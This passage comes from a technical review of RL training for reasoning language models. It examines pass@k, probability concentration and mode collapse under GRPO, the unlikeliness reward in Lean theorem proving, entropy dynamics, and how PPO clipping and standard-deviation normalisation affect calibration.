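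Longer training is an alternative to a teacher, but the evidence on it is mixed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes work in which prolonged training first exploits common solutions, then raises the probability of rare, high-reward ones. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408, which the paper calls a modest genuine gain in reasoning. These figures are for accuracy, not coverage, and in Yue and colleagues' run coverage fell as training continued.

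*Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes asking what a particular base model can already do on a particular task, rather than whether reward training in general does more than sharpen. In its synthetic experiments, outcome rewards improved only those checkpoints that already reached some complete solutions, and mastering the individual steps was not enough. After supervised training on examples of combining the steps produced a few successes, reinforcement learning brought large gains. This would explain why similar algorithms appear only to sharpen a model in one paper and to add new ability in another.

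### What pass@k can and cannot show

Pass@k depends on the number of attempts and the sampling settings, so it cannot establish that a model has no chance of solving a problem. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 77% chance of failing all of 256 attempts. If training then raises the success rate to 50%, the model appears to have gained a new ability, although the base model could already solve the problem occasionally. Likewise, when a model appears to lose the ability to solve a problem after training, its success rate may have fallen from 2% to 0.1% rather than to zero.

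The stricter notion of support, the set of outputs with nonzero probability, also does not settle whether reward training does more than sharpen. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that standard training cannot extend this set. But a language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token a positive value, so in theory the set contains every possible string from the start. The limit applies in practice only when the sampling software cuts off improbable tokens, as in the experiments of Yue and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, who kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would produce a solution if the number of attempts, $k$, were astronomically large. They argue that the base model succeeds at 128 or 1,024 attempts, which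 is feasible in practice.

Lucky guesses are another problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would hit a given answer at least once in 256 attempts 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On the grade-school set GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 such problems had at least one valid solution, as did 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six, which is reassuring, though the sample is small. Programming tests are less vulnerable to lucky guesses because passing a full set of unit tests by luck is hard.

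Chance also affects whether a model solves problems near the limit of its ability. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that the base model could not. Two batches of samples from one unchanged model would also differ on some problems, so one would have to know how much they differ before calling the 5.4% new abilities.

A model's coverage under its own sampling can also understate what it learned in training. The hybrid that took about 4% of its tokens from the GRPO model solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the GRPO model. The 95% interval for that difference is 0.8 to 11.0 points. The hybrid also scored 5.9 points higher than the base model, but the interval for that difference just includes zero. The hybrid thus kept most of the accuracy gain without the full loss of variety,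 although it has to run both models for every token.

A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer among the attempts. The tempered policy in the four-output example has a pass@16 of 0.87, but 88% of its samples give the same wrong answer. A user who took agreement among samples as a confidence score would give that answer a confidence of about 0.88.

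## How reward-driven updates concentrate probability

In many of the pass@k results, models lose solutions during GRPO training that they could produce before it. This loss comes from how gradient updates move probability between outputs and from the small number of responses used for each update, and maximising expected reward does not require it.

### Optimal policies under a 0/1 reward

When a correct output earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward on a prompt is the total probability of the correct outputs, $\mathcal{Y}^+$:

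$$J=\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}^+}\pi(y \mid x)$$

The objective has a maximum of 1, which any policy that gives only correct outputs reaches. The same is true in KL-regularised training with a coefficient of zero. An optimal policy can therefore collapse onto one correct output or spread its probability over several.

Ma and colleagues state a stronger result, that without an entropy term, any optimal policy puts probability 1 on a single response. They conclude that overconfidence is a structural consequence of RLVR. Their linear-programming proof shows only that some optimal policy gives a single response. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, and the possible distributions form a simplex whose corners are the single-response policies, so there is always a maximum at a corner. But when several corners are optimal, so are all mixtures of them. In their appendix, Ma and colleagues find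 that any distribution over correct responses achieves the optimal value, and they then limit the conclusion to optima at corners.

If a mathematics problem has only one right answer, the objective does require probability to concentrate on that answer, because every optimal policy always gives it. An optimal policy can still spread probability over many different solutions that reach the answer. A reward that also distinguishes between correct outputs, for instance through a small bonus for brevity, could leave a single solution as the only optimum.

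### Why the more common correct output gains

Since all correct outputs earn the same reward, the balance between them depends on the path that training takes. The simplest case is a policy over a short list of outputs, with one adjustable logit $z_i$ for each and probabilities $\pi_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Differentiating the expected reward $J=\sum_k\pi_k r_k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-J)=\pi_i\,a_i$$

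Gradient ascent changes each output's logit at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage $a_i$. The probability is a factor because the policy samples common outputs more often, and each sample contributes to the update.

Suppose that correct output A has probability 0.3, correct output B has 0.1 and a wrong output has 0.6. The expected reward is 0.4, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.6 and the wrong output has −0.4. The logits change at these rates:

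- A: $0.3\times0.6=0.18$
- B: $0.1\times0.6=0.06$
- Wrong: $0.6\times(-0.4)=-0.24$

A's logit rises three times as fast as B's, although both receive the same reward. This gap comes entirely from the positive updates. The wrong output's logit falls, but the freed probability goes to A and B in proportion to what they already have, so it does not contribute to the gap.

The natural gradient avoids this effect. It measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, using the Fisher information, instead of by how far the logits move. For a softmax policy this cancels the factor $\pi_i$, and each logit changes at the rate $a_i$. A and B both rise at 0.6, so their ratio stays at 3 to 1, as it does under tilting. Following the two rules as the probabilities change gives these distributions:

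| Stage | Correct A | Correct B | Wrong | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Ordinary gradient, 90% accuracy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Ordinary gradient, 99% accuracy | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 24 |
| Natural gradient, 99% accuracy | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 3 |

Under the ordinary gradient, B's probability rises at first because the wrong output loses so much probability. B's probability is back to its starting value by 90% accuracy, and then it falls.

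Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general formula for any two outputs:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=\pi_i a_i-\pi_j a_j$$

The theorem is too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that collapse is unavoidable for any policy that maximises expected return, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm. Natural gradient ascent maximises the same expected return but does not change the relative probabilities of equally rewarded outputs. An entropy or KL term changes the objective, and the new optimum can be spread over many outputs.

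Sinha and colleagues also overstate how fast the ratio grows. They infer exponential growth by treating the advantages as fixed. Under a 0/1 reward, the advantage of a correct output is 1 minus the accuracy, so it shrinks towards zero as the policy improves. In the example, the ratio keeps growing as accuracy approaches 100%, but more and more slowly.

Their experiments do show collapse under ordinary training. In one, an agent moves through a grid to one of two end points with equal rewards. There are 35 paths to one end point and 7 to the other. An agent trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the 35-path end point nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. In a language model, an answer reachable through many derivations or wordings would have a similar initial advantage.

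It is unclear how strongly the softmax result applies to language models. A network's logits share parameters, and optimisers such as Adam rescale each parameter's update, so training follows neither of the two rules exactly.

### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the probability of its outcome to remove the advantage of common outcomes. A distribution is then stationary if each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. With a 0/1 reward, such a distribution gives all correct outcomes equal probability. They estimate each outcome's probability from its share of the sampled group, with a floor to prevent extreme values, and then run GRPO as usual.

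Suppose a group of 16 outputs contains twelve copies of a correct output A, two of another correct output B, and two wrong outputs. Ordinary GRPO gives every correct output an advantage of +0.38. After scaling, the reward is 1.33 for each A and 8 for each B, so the mean reward is 2. The advantages become −0.29 for A, +2.60 for B and −0.87 for the wrong outputs. The update therefore makes A less probable, even though it is correct, and moves probability to B.

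Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known, finite set of valid answers, and measured the share of those answers that a trained model produced. Scaling raised this share from GRPO's 16.0% to 43.9% for causal graphs, from 31.6% to 90.0% for three-dimensional structures and from 9.5% to 60.7% for Boolean programs. Both methods included a KL penalty toward the pretrained model. The 43.9% is the best result from fifteen combinations of group size and probability floor, and used a group of 16. With the same floor, a group of 32 gave 25.6% and a group of four gave 17.6%, barely better than GRPO.

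On a mathematics problem with one right answer, counting by final answer divides the reward of every correct response by the same number. GRPO's normalisation then cancels that factor, so the update doesn't change. Counting whole solutions does not help either if every solution in the group is worded differently, because the method needs outcomes that repeat within a group. The method therefore suits tasks with many distinct, countable answers better than it suits ordinary RLVR.

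### Correct outputs that the sample misses

The softmax formula assumes the exact gradient, but real training estimates it from a few responses. An output with a probability of 0.01 has only a 15% chance of appearing in a group of 16 responses, by the same formula as for pass@k. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 responses.

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, work out what happens to correct outputs that the group misses. They sort responses into modes, each of which covers responses with the same line of reasoning. They then take the KL-regularised objective and replace the expected advantage with the average over one group. If mode $i$ occurs $N_i$ times and has advantage $A_i$, the best policy for that group is

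$$\hat\pi_i=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref},i}\;e^{N_iA_i/(\beta G)}}{Z'}$$

where $Z'$ is the sum of the numerators over all modes. A single gradient step moves only part of the way to this policy. For a mode that the group missed, $N_i$ is zero, so its probability is simply divided by $Z'$. It falls if $Z'$ is above 1, even if the mode is correct.

For example, suppose a policy gives probability 0.70 to a common correct mode, 0.01 to a rare correct mode and 0.29 to a wrong mode. A group of 16 responses contains twelve from the common mode, four wrong ones and none from the rare mode. With a KL coefficient of 1, $Z'$ is 1.28, so the rare mode falls to 0.008 while the common one rises to 0.84. If the common and wrong modes swap probabilities and the group contains four correct and twelve wrong responses, $Z'$ is 0.91 and the rare mode rises to 0.011. Unsampled solutions thus gain probability while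 the policy mostly fails on a problem and lose it once the policy mostly succeeds. Fan and colleagues prove that unsampled solutions lose probability whenever every sampled correct mode is more probable than every sampled wrong one.

Some researchers attribute collapse to sampling because the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective multiplies the probabilities of all correct modes by the same factor. But in the softmax example, A gains on B even under the ordinary gradient, which has no sampling error. Larger groups should therefore reduce collapse but not eliminate it.

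In a small experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a softmax classifier on the input "Persian" for 500 steps, rewarding both "Cat" and "Persian" as correct labels. The classifier always collapsed to one label, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger groups delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Collapse was slowest with normalised advantages and fastest with raw rewards. Momentum and the AdamW optimiser usually sped it up.

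A baseline estimated from a small group can also be wrong. If a policy solves a problem half the time but only two of eight sampled responses are right, each right response gets an advantage of 0.75 before normalisation instead of 0.5. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate that about half of all groups inflate advantages in this way, and they argue that inflating advantages does more harm than deflating them. They trained their models with graded scores, so their results are only weak evidence about 0/1 rewards. They also cite a more relevant result from Zhu and colleagues, who found that penalising only wrong responses improved pass@k at every $k$, while reinforcing only correct ones reduced diversity. We would expect this from the softmax example, where only the positive updates widened the gap between A and B.

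#### Spread to related prompts

Concentration on one prompt can affect others because all prompts share the model's parameters. To first order, a training step changes the log-probability of a response at a rate given in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026):

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi(y_i \mid x)=\eta\sum_{j=1}^{G}A_j\,\langle g_i,g_j\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_j$ is the gradient of the log-probability of response $j$. The inner product $\langle g_i,g_j\rangle$ is large when the same parameter changes would raise the probability of both responses. The formula also applies when responses $i$ and $j$ answer different prompts, so reinforcing a method on one algebra problem can raise that method's probability on similar problems. Fan and colleagues call this semantic coupling. They derive conditions under which a mode seen in the training group gains more on a related prompt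 than an unseen correct mode, and therefore displaces it.

They tested the idea with the same classifier, training it only on "Persian" and tracking how often it labeled a Siamese input "Siamese". Accuracy on Siamese fell, and it fell faster when the two inputs were more alike. Larger groups made the decline worse, although they had delayed collapse on the training input. Each input to the classifier is just four numbers, so the experiment shows that the mechanism is possible but not how large its effect is in a language model.

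Fan and colleagues tested a remedy in language models by multiplying the advantage of correct responses by the number of wrong responses in the group, which shifts weight from easy problems to hard ones. For three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, average pass@8 on six mathematics benchmarks was 1.9 to 2.4 points higher than with GRPO. The comparison used each method's best checkpoint. It also provides little evidence about unsampled solutions, because the remedy gives all correct responses to a problem the same weight.

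### Rank bias in theorem proving

Theorem proving offers a cleaner test on a language model. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) used Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof, so a lucky guess at the final answer cannot earn a reward. They took DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model already fine-tuned to write Lean proofs, and trained it with GRPO for one pass over about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each and a KL coefficient of 0.02. They tested it on 200 held-out theorems.

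GRPO clearly raised the success rate for 1 to 16 attempts. The gain shrank as the number of attempts grew, and at the largest attempt counts, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the starting model.

He et al. explain why success over many attempts depends on rare proofs. Suppose that training raises the probability of a correct proof by a relative 20%. If the model proves a theorem half the time, its one-attempt success rises from 50% to 60%, but success within 512 attempts was already almost certain. If the model proves the theorem once in 512 attempts on average, the same increase hardly affects one-attempt success but raises success within 512 attempts from 63% to 70%. To improve pass@N, the chance of success within N attempts, training must therefore raise the probability of proofs that the model generates about once in N attempts.

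He and colleagues ranked 32 attempts at each of the first 800 training problems by their probability under the starting model, then checked which correct proofs had become more probable by the end of GRPO training. The more probable a correct proof was at the start, the more likely it was to have become more probable, and the rarest correct proofs almost never had. They call this rank bias. A small network choosing among 128 actions showed the same pattern, and its pass@32 fell during training when they tightened the criterion for success.

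GRPO's objective does not itself favour common proofs. It depends on the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one, so a 20% rise counts the same for a rare proof as for a common one. He et al. suspect that the optimiser introduces a bias towards common proofs. The softmax calculation suggests a more specific reason. The policy samples common kinds of proof more often, and because similar proofs share parameters, rewarding one also makes the others more likely. A rare proof may be sampled only once and get a single small update.

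#### The unlikeliness reward

To counter rank bias, He and colleagues give correct proofs a smaller reward the more probable they are under the current policy. The most probable attempt in a group earns 0.75 if it is correct, and the reward rises with each rank to almost 1 for the least probable. Wrong proofs still earn 0. Training skips groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, so rewards within a group never differ because of rank alone.

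A correct proof can get a negative advantage, although He and colleagues write that correctness still determines the direction of each update. For example, if 30 of 32 attempts are correct, the mean reward is about 0.82, so a correct proof that earns 0.75 falls below the mean. Penalizing some correct proofs may be part of why the method works. In the run with two passes over each batch, the number of distinct proofs fell at first and later recovered, while in the other runs it only declined.

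They also found that repeating the gradient step on the same batch helps. GRPO's clipping stops raising a response's probability once it has grown by a set factor. Common proofs reach this limit first, so later steps raise the probability of rarer ones. Each extra pass adds about 70 seconds to a training step that otherwise takes about 190 seconds, and training became unstable at four passes.

The following table shows how many of the 9,600 training problems each run solved at least once in its 32 attempts at each. Each run went through the problems only once, so it made all its attempts at a problem before training on it.

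| Run | Passes per batch | KL coefficient | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | – | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The best run solved 205 more problems than the default GRPO run, but it also used a stronger KL penalty and a second pass. It solved 57 more than the run that shared those settings but lacked the unlikeliness reward. He and colleagues give no margin of error for these counts. A control run with only the stronger KL penalty stopped the losses at large $N$ but did not substantially improve on the starting model.

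On the held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially improved success at large $N$ but lowered it slightly at one and two attempts. With two passes, it also reversed the rank bias, so that rare correct proofs became more likely to gain probability than common ones. Extra passes without the unlikeliness reward left the bias in place but strengthened all the updates enough to make rare proofs more probable too.

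However, ordinary GRPO does not always reduce coverage at large $N$. The starting model used by He and colleagues proved 83.1% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, while DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained version of that model proved 87.5%. He and colleagues reached 88.8% in a larger run with the unlikeliness reward. The setup and training data may matter as much as the reward. He and colleagues caution that models which write long chains of reasoning may behave differently from their prover, whose proofs nearly all fit within 512 tokens.

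### Entropy loss during training

In ordinary language-model training, nobody can list all the correct solutions and watch their probabilities. Researchers usually track entropy instead. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) defines the entropy of the next-token distribution after a given context $s$ as

$$H(s)=-\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid s)\log\pi(a \mid s)$$

and averages it over the positions in sampled responses. It is zero when the policy is certain of every token.

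Cui, Zhang and colleagues found that entropy falls steeply early in RLVR while accuracy rises. They summarise their work in *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the verl training library. A blog post with the same title as their paper, *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), gives some details. They trained eleven models from four families, using three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 gradient steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

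Cui and colleagues fit the relation between entropy $H$ and performance $R$ with

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. When entropy reaches zero, performance reaches a ceiling of $b-a$, and they describe training as trading entropy for performance until none is left. The formula describes how the two quantities move together in these runs. By itself it does not show that lower entropy causes better performance, or that a policy must lose entropy to improve.

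Their explanation for the fall resembles the softmax calculation. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* derives the rate at which entropy changes:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=-\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\!\left(\log\pi,\ \frac{d\log\pi}{dt}\right)$$

Entropy falls when already probable outputs gain probability and rises when improbable ones do. In the example with A at 0.3, B at 0.1 and the wrong output at 0.6, entropy rises at first because the most probable output is losing probability. Once A dominates, its further gains reduce entropy. Under the ordinary gradient, entropy goes from 0.90 at the start to 0.22 at 99% accuracy. Under the natural gradient, it would be 0.61 at the same accuracy because B keeps its share relative to A. According to verl, the covariance stays positive in actual training, which would explain a steady decline in entropy.

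Later work gives this explanation mixed support. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the covariance with the measured change in entropy during training and found generally weak rank correlations. It suggests that the mismatch arises because the theory assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, while training uses a different optimiser. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) cites work by Hao and colleagues in which a first-order approximation closely tracked the exact change in entropy. Both findings may be right, since they concern different approximations. The covariance formula seems a reasonable explanation of why entropy tends to fall, but a poor predictor of the change at a given step.

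A policy can improve while losing much less entropy than the fitted curve would suggest. Cui and colleagues also proposed two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, that restrict updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than GRPO at the point where GRPO's had levelled off. KL-Cov also had higher average accuracy than GRPO over seven mathematics benchmarks, by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.4 for Qwen2.5-32B. The larger model's gain over GRPO was 15.0 points on AIME 2024 (from 21.8% to 36.8%) but only 0.4 on MATH-500 (from 84.2% to 84.6%).

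Keeping entropy high does not guarantee better results either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites research in which explicitly training a model to reduce its entropy improved performance. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several variants of GRPO, and their ranking by accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy. One variant, GTPO, brought entropy close to zero early in training but scored 61.0% on MATH-500 with a 3-billion-parameter model and 71.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Clip-Cov had the best average of any method on the smaller model, but on the larger one its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses grew to the length limit and stopped including a final answer.

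On MATH-500 with the larger model, a variant called DAPO had the highest accuracy under greedy decoding, at 77.2%, but KL-Cov had higher coverage, solving 94.0% of problems within 64 attempts compared with DAPO's 92.6%. Average entropy alone cannot explain such differences, because it measures how much the policy varies its tokens, not whether that variation produces different correct solutions. For example, a policy that rewords one proof in many ways can have the same average entropy as one that produces several different proofs.

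## What trust regions and KL penalties limit

Most reinforcement-learning methods for language models use a trust region, a KL penalty or both. A trust region limits how far one update may move from the policy that generated the current batch of responses. A KL penalty lowers the training objective as the policy moves further from a reference policy, which usually stays fixed throughout training. Many updates can together move the policy far from where it started, even if each one stays within a tight trust region.

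### From TRPO's constraint to PPO's clip

Generating responses is slow, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The objective corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x,y_{<t})}$$

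Without a limit, the optimiser would push the ratios of rewarded tokens up as far as it could on the evidence of a single batch. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) therefore adds a constraint:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_t\big(\rho_t\hat A_t\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_t\big(D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big)\le\delta$$

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains that TRPO solves this problem using a linear approximation to the objective and a quadratic approximation to the constraint. The solution to the simplified problem is a natural-gradient step whose length depends on $\delta$. In the earlier softmax example, the natural gradient kept two equally rewarded outputs at their original ratio of 3 to 1, so in that simple setting TRPO's trust region does not help a common correct output displace a rare one.

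TRPO is fairly complicated to implement, and PPO replaces its constraint with a change to the objective that ordinary gradient ascent can handle:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_t\Big(\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it. With the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Taking the minimum makes the effect depend on the direction in which the ratio has moved:

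| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None, the token has gained enough |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Raises the token |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None, the token has lost enough |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Lowers the token |

If the objective used only the clipped term, a token whose probability had moved in the wrong direction would get no correction. Xie and colleagues omit the minimum from their statement of PPO's objective, but their argument about confidence does not depend on it.

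Schulman and colleagues describe the clip as removing the incentive to leave the interval, but a ratio can still leave it. A large gradient step can move it from 1.1 to 1.4, and updates to other tokens can push it further because all tokens share the model's parameters.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1. With clipping at 0.2, the average score was 0.82. The best version with a KL penalty on each update averaged 0.74, and training with no limit averaged −0.39, because on one task it did far worse than a random policy. The clip thus remedied unstable updates, but the experiments did not measure calibration.

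### What the clip allows over many batches

GRPO uses the same clipped objective with its group advantages. After each batch, the current policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and the permitted interval moves with it, so small steps can compound. If every batch moved a token's ratio to the bound of 1.2, a probability of 0.05 would reach $0.05\times1.2^{16}=0.92$ after 16 batches, and a probability of 0.01 would pass 0.9 after 25. Training runs often last for hundreds of batches. A particular prompt may come up only a few times, but updates can repeatedly favor or disfavor the same tokens and methods when these recur across many prompts.

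The bound also restricts rare tokens more than common ones in absolute terms. In one batch, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops. The upper clip never affects a token with a probability above 0.83, because 1.2 times that probability is more than 1. DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, addresses this by raising the upper bound on the probability ratio to 1.28 while leaving the lower one at 0.8. A token at 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128, which is still a small change for one batch.

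A limit on KL divergence would constrain tokens differently from the ratio clip. Suppose that a token competes with a single alternative and that the divergence from the old distribution may not exceed 0.01. A token with probability 0.01 could then rise to 0.031, while one with probability 0.9 could rise only to 0.937. The ratio clip stops the rare token at 0.012, a divergence of 0.0002, but would let the common one reach 0.99, a divergence of 0.14.

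The ratio clip lets every token probability below 0.83 grow by up to the same factor per batch. Common outputs tend to reach that limit first, as common proofs did in He and colleagues' experiments, so the clip doesn't necessarily cause common solutions to dominate.

The clip has no effect when each batch gets only one gradient step, because the policy being updated is the one that generated the responses. Every ratio equals 1, and the gradient is the plain policy gradient. Any sharpening in such a run must have another cause. Only the learning rate and any gradient clipping in the optimiser limit the size of the step.

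### Whether trust-region methods cause overconfidence

Xie and colleagues argue that trust-region methods such as PPO and GRPO make models overconfident because weighting by advantage moves probability onto high-reward tokens until those are almost certain, even when the advantage is slight. This explanation has little to do with the limit on the update. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between the questions in a set, and "yes" is right for 60% of them. The policy with the highest expected reward always answers "yes", so its token probability of 1 exceeds its accuracy by 40 percentage points. The same is true without a trust region, because the optimum depends on the reward.

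Bereket and Leskovec tested the algorithms more directly by training models to state the probability of a partly random yes/no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning the expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability, so an algorithm that maximises the reward correctly should produce calibrated forecasts.

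In the synthetic task, each of 10,000 questions belonged to one of 20 categories, and each category had its own true rate of "yes" answers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A table of adjustable parameters stood in for the language model and chose one of 99 tokens, which represented probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99.

The second task used data from a real screen that suppressed about 2,000 genes with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Qwen3-4B read the name of a gene and a list of marker genes describing a pattern of gene activity in cells, then stated the probability that suppressing the gene would strongly affect the pattern. Bereket and Leskovec selected equal numbers of strong effects and non-effects, and they tested the model on genes whose suppression did not appear in the training examples.

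| Algorithm | Synthetic ECE | Synthetic AUROC | CRISPR ECE | CRISPR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

AUROC measures how well the stated probabilities separate "yes" outcomes from "no" outcomes. When any forecast above 0.5 counts as a "yes", all four algorithms were about equally accurate, at 75% on the synthetic task and 67% to 68% on the CRISPR task.

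On the synthetic task, the model trained with GRPO output a confidence of 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every other category. True rates between 0.5 and 1 average about 0.75, so a constant confidence of 0.99 gives an error of 0.24, almost exactly the measured ECE. After GRPO, the model's confidence therefore indicated only whether the true rate was above one half.

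The CRISPR comparison is somewhat less even. For the three other algorithms, Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward, which was step 180 each time. They also tested GRPO at step 180, to see what it converged to, although its validation reward had begun to fall early in training. An earlier GRPO checkpoint would presumably have looked better.

#### The clipping ablation

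To test whether clipping contributed to GRPO's overconfidence, Bereket and Leskovec repeated the synthetic experiment with one gradient step per batch and no clip, with ten steps and a clip of 0.2, and with ten steps and a clip of 0.001, which stops most updates almost at once. GRPO's ECE was 0.239 in all three settings, while the other three algorithms stayed at 0.008 or below. All four CRISPR runs used the clipped objective with eight updates per batch, and three produced calibrated forecasts. PPO, for which Schulman and colleagues invented the clip, was well calibrated. Clipping therefore neither caused nor prevented GRPO's overconfidence.

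#### How dividing by the standard deviation biases the forecast

All the forecasts in a group refer to the same observed outcome. Let $p$ be the true probability of "yes" and $r(\hat p,a)$ the reward for stating $\hat p$ when the outcome is $a$. Bereket and Leskovec show that GRPO's average advantage for a forecast is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat A)\approx\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\big(r(\hat p,1)-\mu_1\big)+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\big(r(\hat p,0)-\mu_0\big)$$

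where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the policy's mean rewards after a "yes" and a "no", and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the typical standard deviations of the rewards in a group. The true advantage is the same expression without the two divisors. Once forecasts cluster above one half, rewards vary more after a "no" than after a "yes", so $\sigma_0$ is the larger divisor and the penalty for overconfidence counts for less.

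In a small example, the true probability is 0.7, half the group states 0.6, and the other half states 0.8. The forecasts of 0.8 have a raw advantage of 0.144 after a "yes" and −0.347 after a "no". Weighted by how often each outcome happens, their average advantage is −0.003, so the true objective very slightly favours 0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the two advantages into +1 and −1, and the average becomes $0.7-0.3=0.4$. GRPO therefore pushes the policy strongly toward 0.8.

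The same thing happens with any pair of forecasts. The higher forecast's average advantage is proportional to $2p-1$, so it is positive whenever the true probability $p$ is above one half. Over many batches, this leads to the 0.99s and 0.01s in the experiment. Without the division, the average advantage is the true advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ forecasts, which changes only the size of the step. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias in the advantages under the Brier score, another proper scoring rule based on squared error, but they did not train models with that score.

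These results concern models rewarded for the probabilities they stated. In ordinary RLVR, the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the answer key does not vary at random. Dividing by the standard deviation then changes how much weight a group gets, but right answers still have a positive advantage and wrong answers a negative one. The bias that Bereket and Leskovec derive therefore cannot explain overconfidence after training on mathematics. Their experiment refutes the claim that PPO-style updates make a model overconfident whatever the reward, but it does not show what PPO does to confidence when the model is rewarded for correct answers.

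### PPO with a reward for correct answers

*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far PPO sharpens a policy under such a reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a clip of 0.2 and no KL penalty, and tracked the probability of the most likely next token, averaged over positions. This average rose to about 0.99 on the MATH problems and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It rose more slowly, and to only about 0.88, on a third task, in which a separate model scored responses for helpfulness and harmlessness on a continuous scale.

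Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the 0/1 reward, which encourages the policy to settle on one valid path. That is plausible but hard to establish from three tasks, and open-ended prose also allows more acceptable next words than algebra does, whatever the reward. They did not measure calibration. A policy that is nearly certain of every token can be well calibrated if its answers are nearly always right, but accuracy here was 57% on MATH and 64% on Countdown. This doesn't show that the policy was miscalibrated, because the average token probability is not a confidence score for the answer.

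The experiment shows that a policy can become almost deterministic within a few hundred steps despite a clip of 0.2, which is consistent with the compounding arithmetic.

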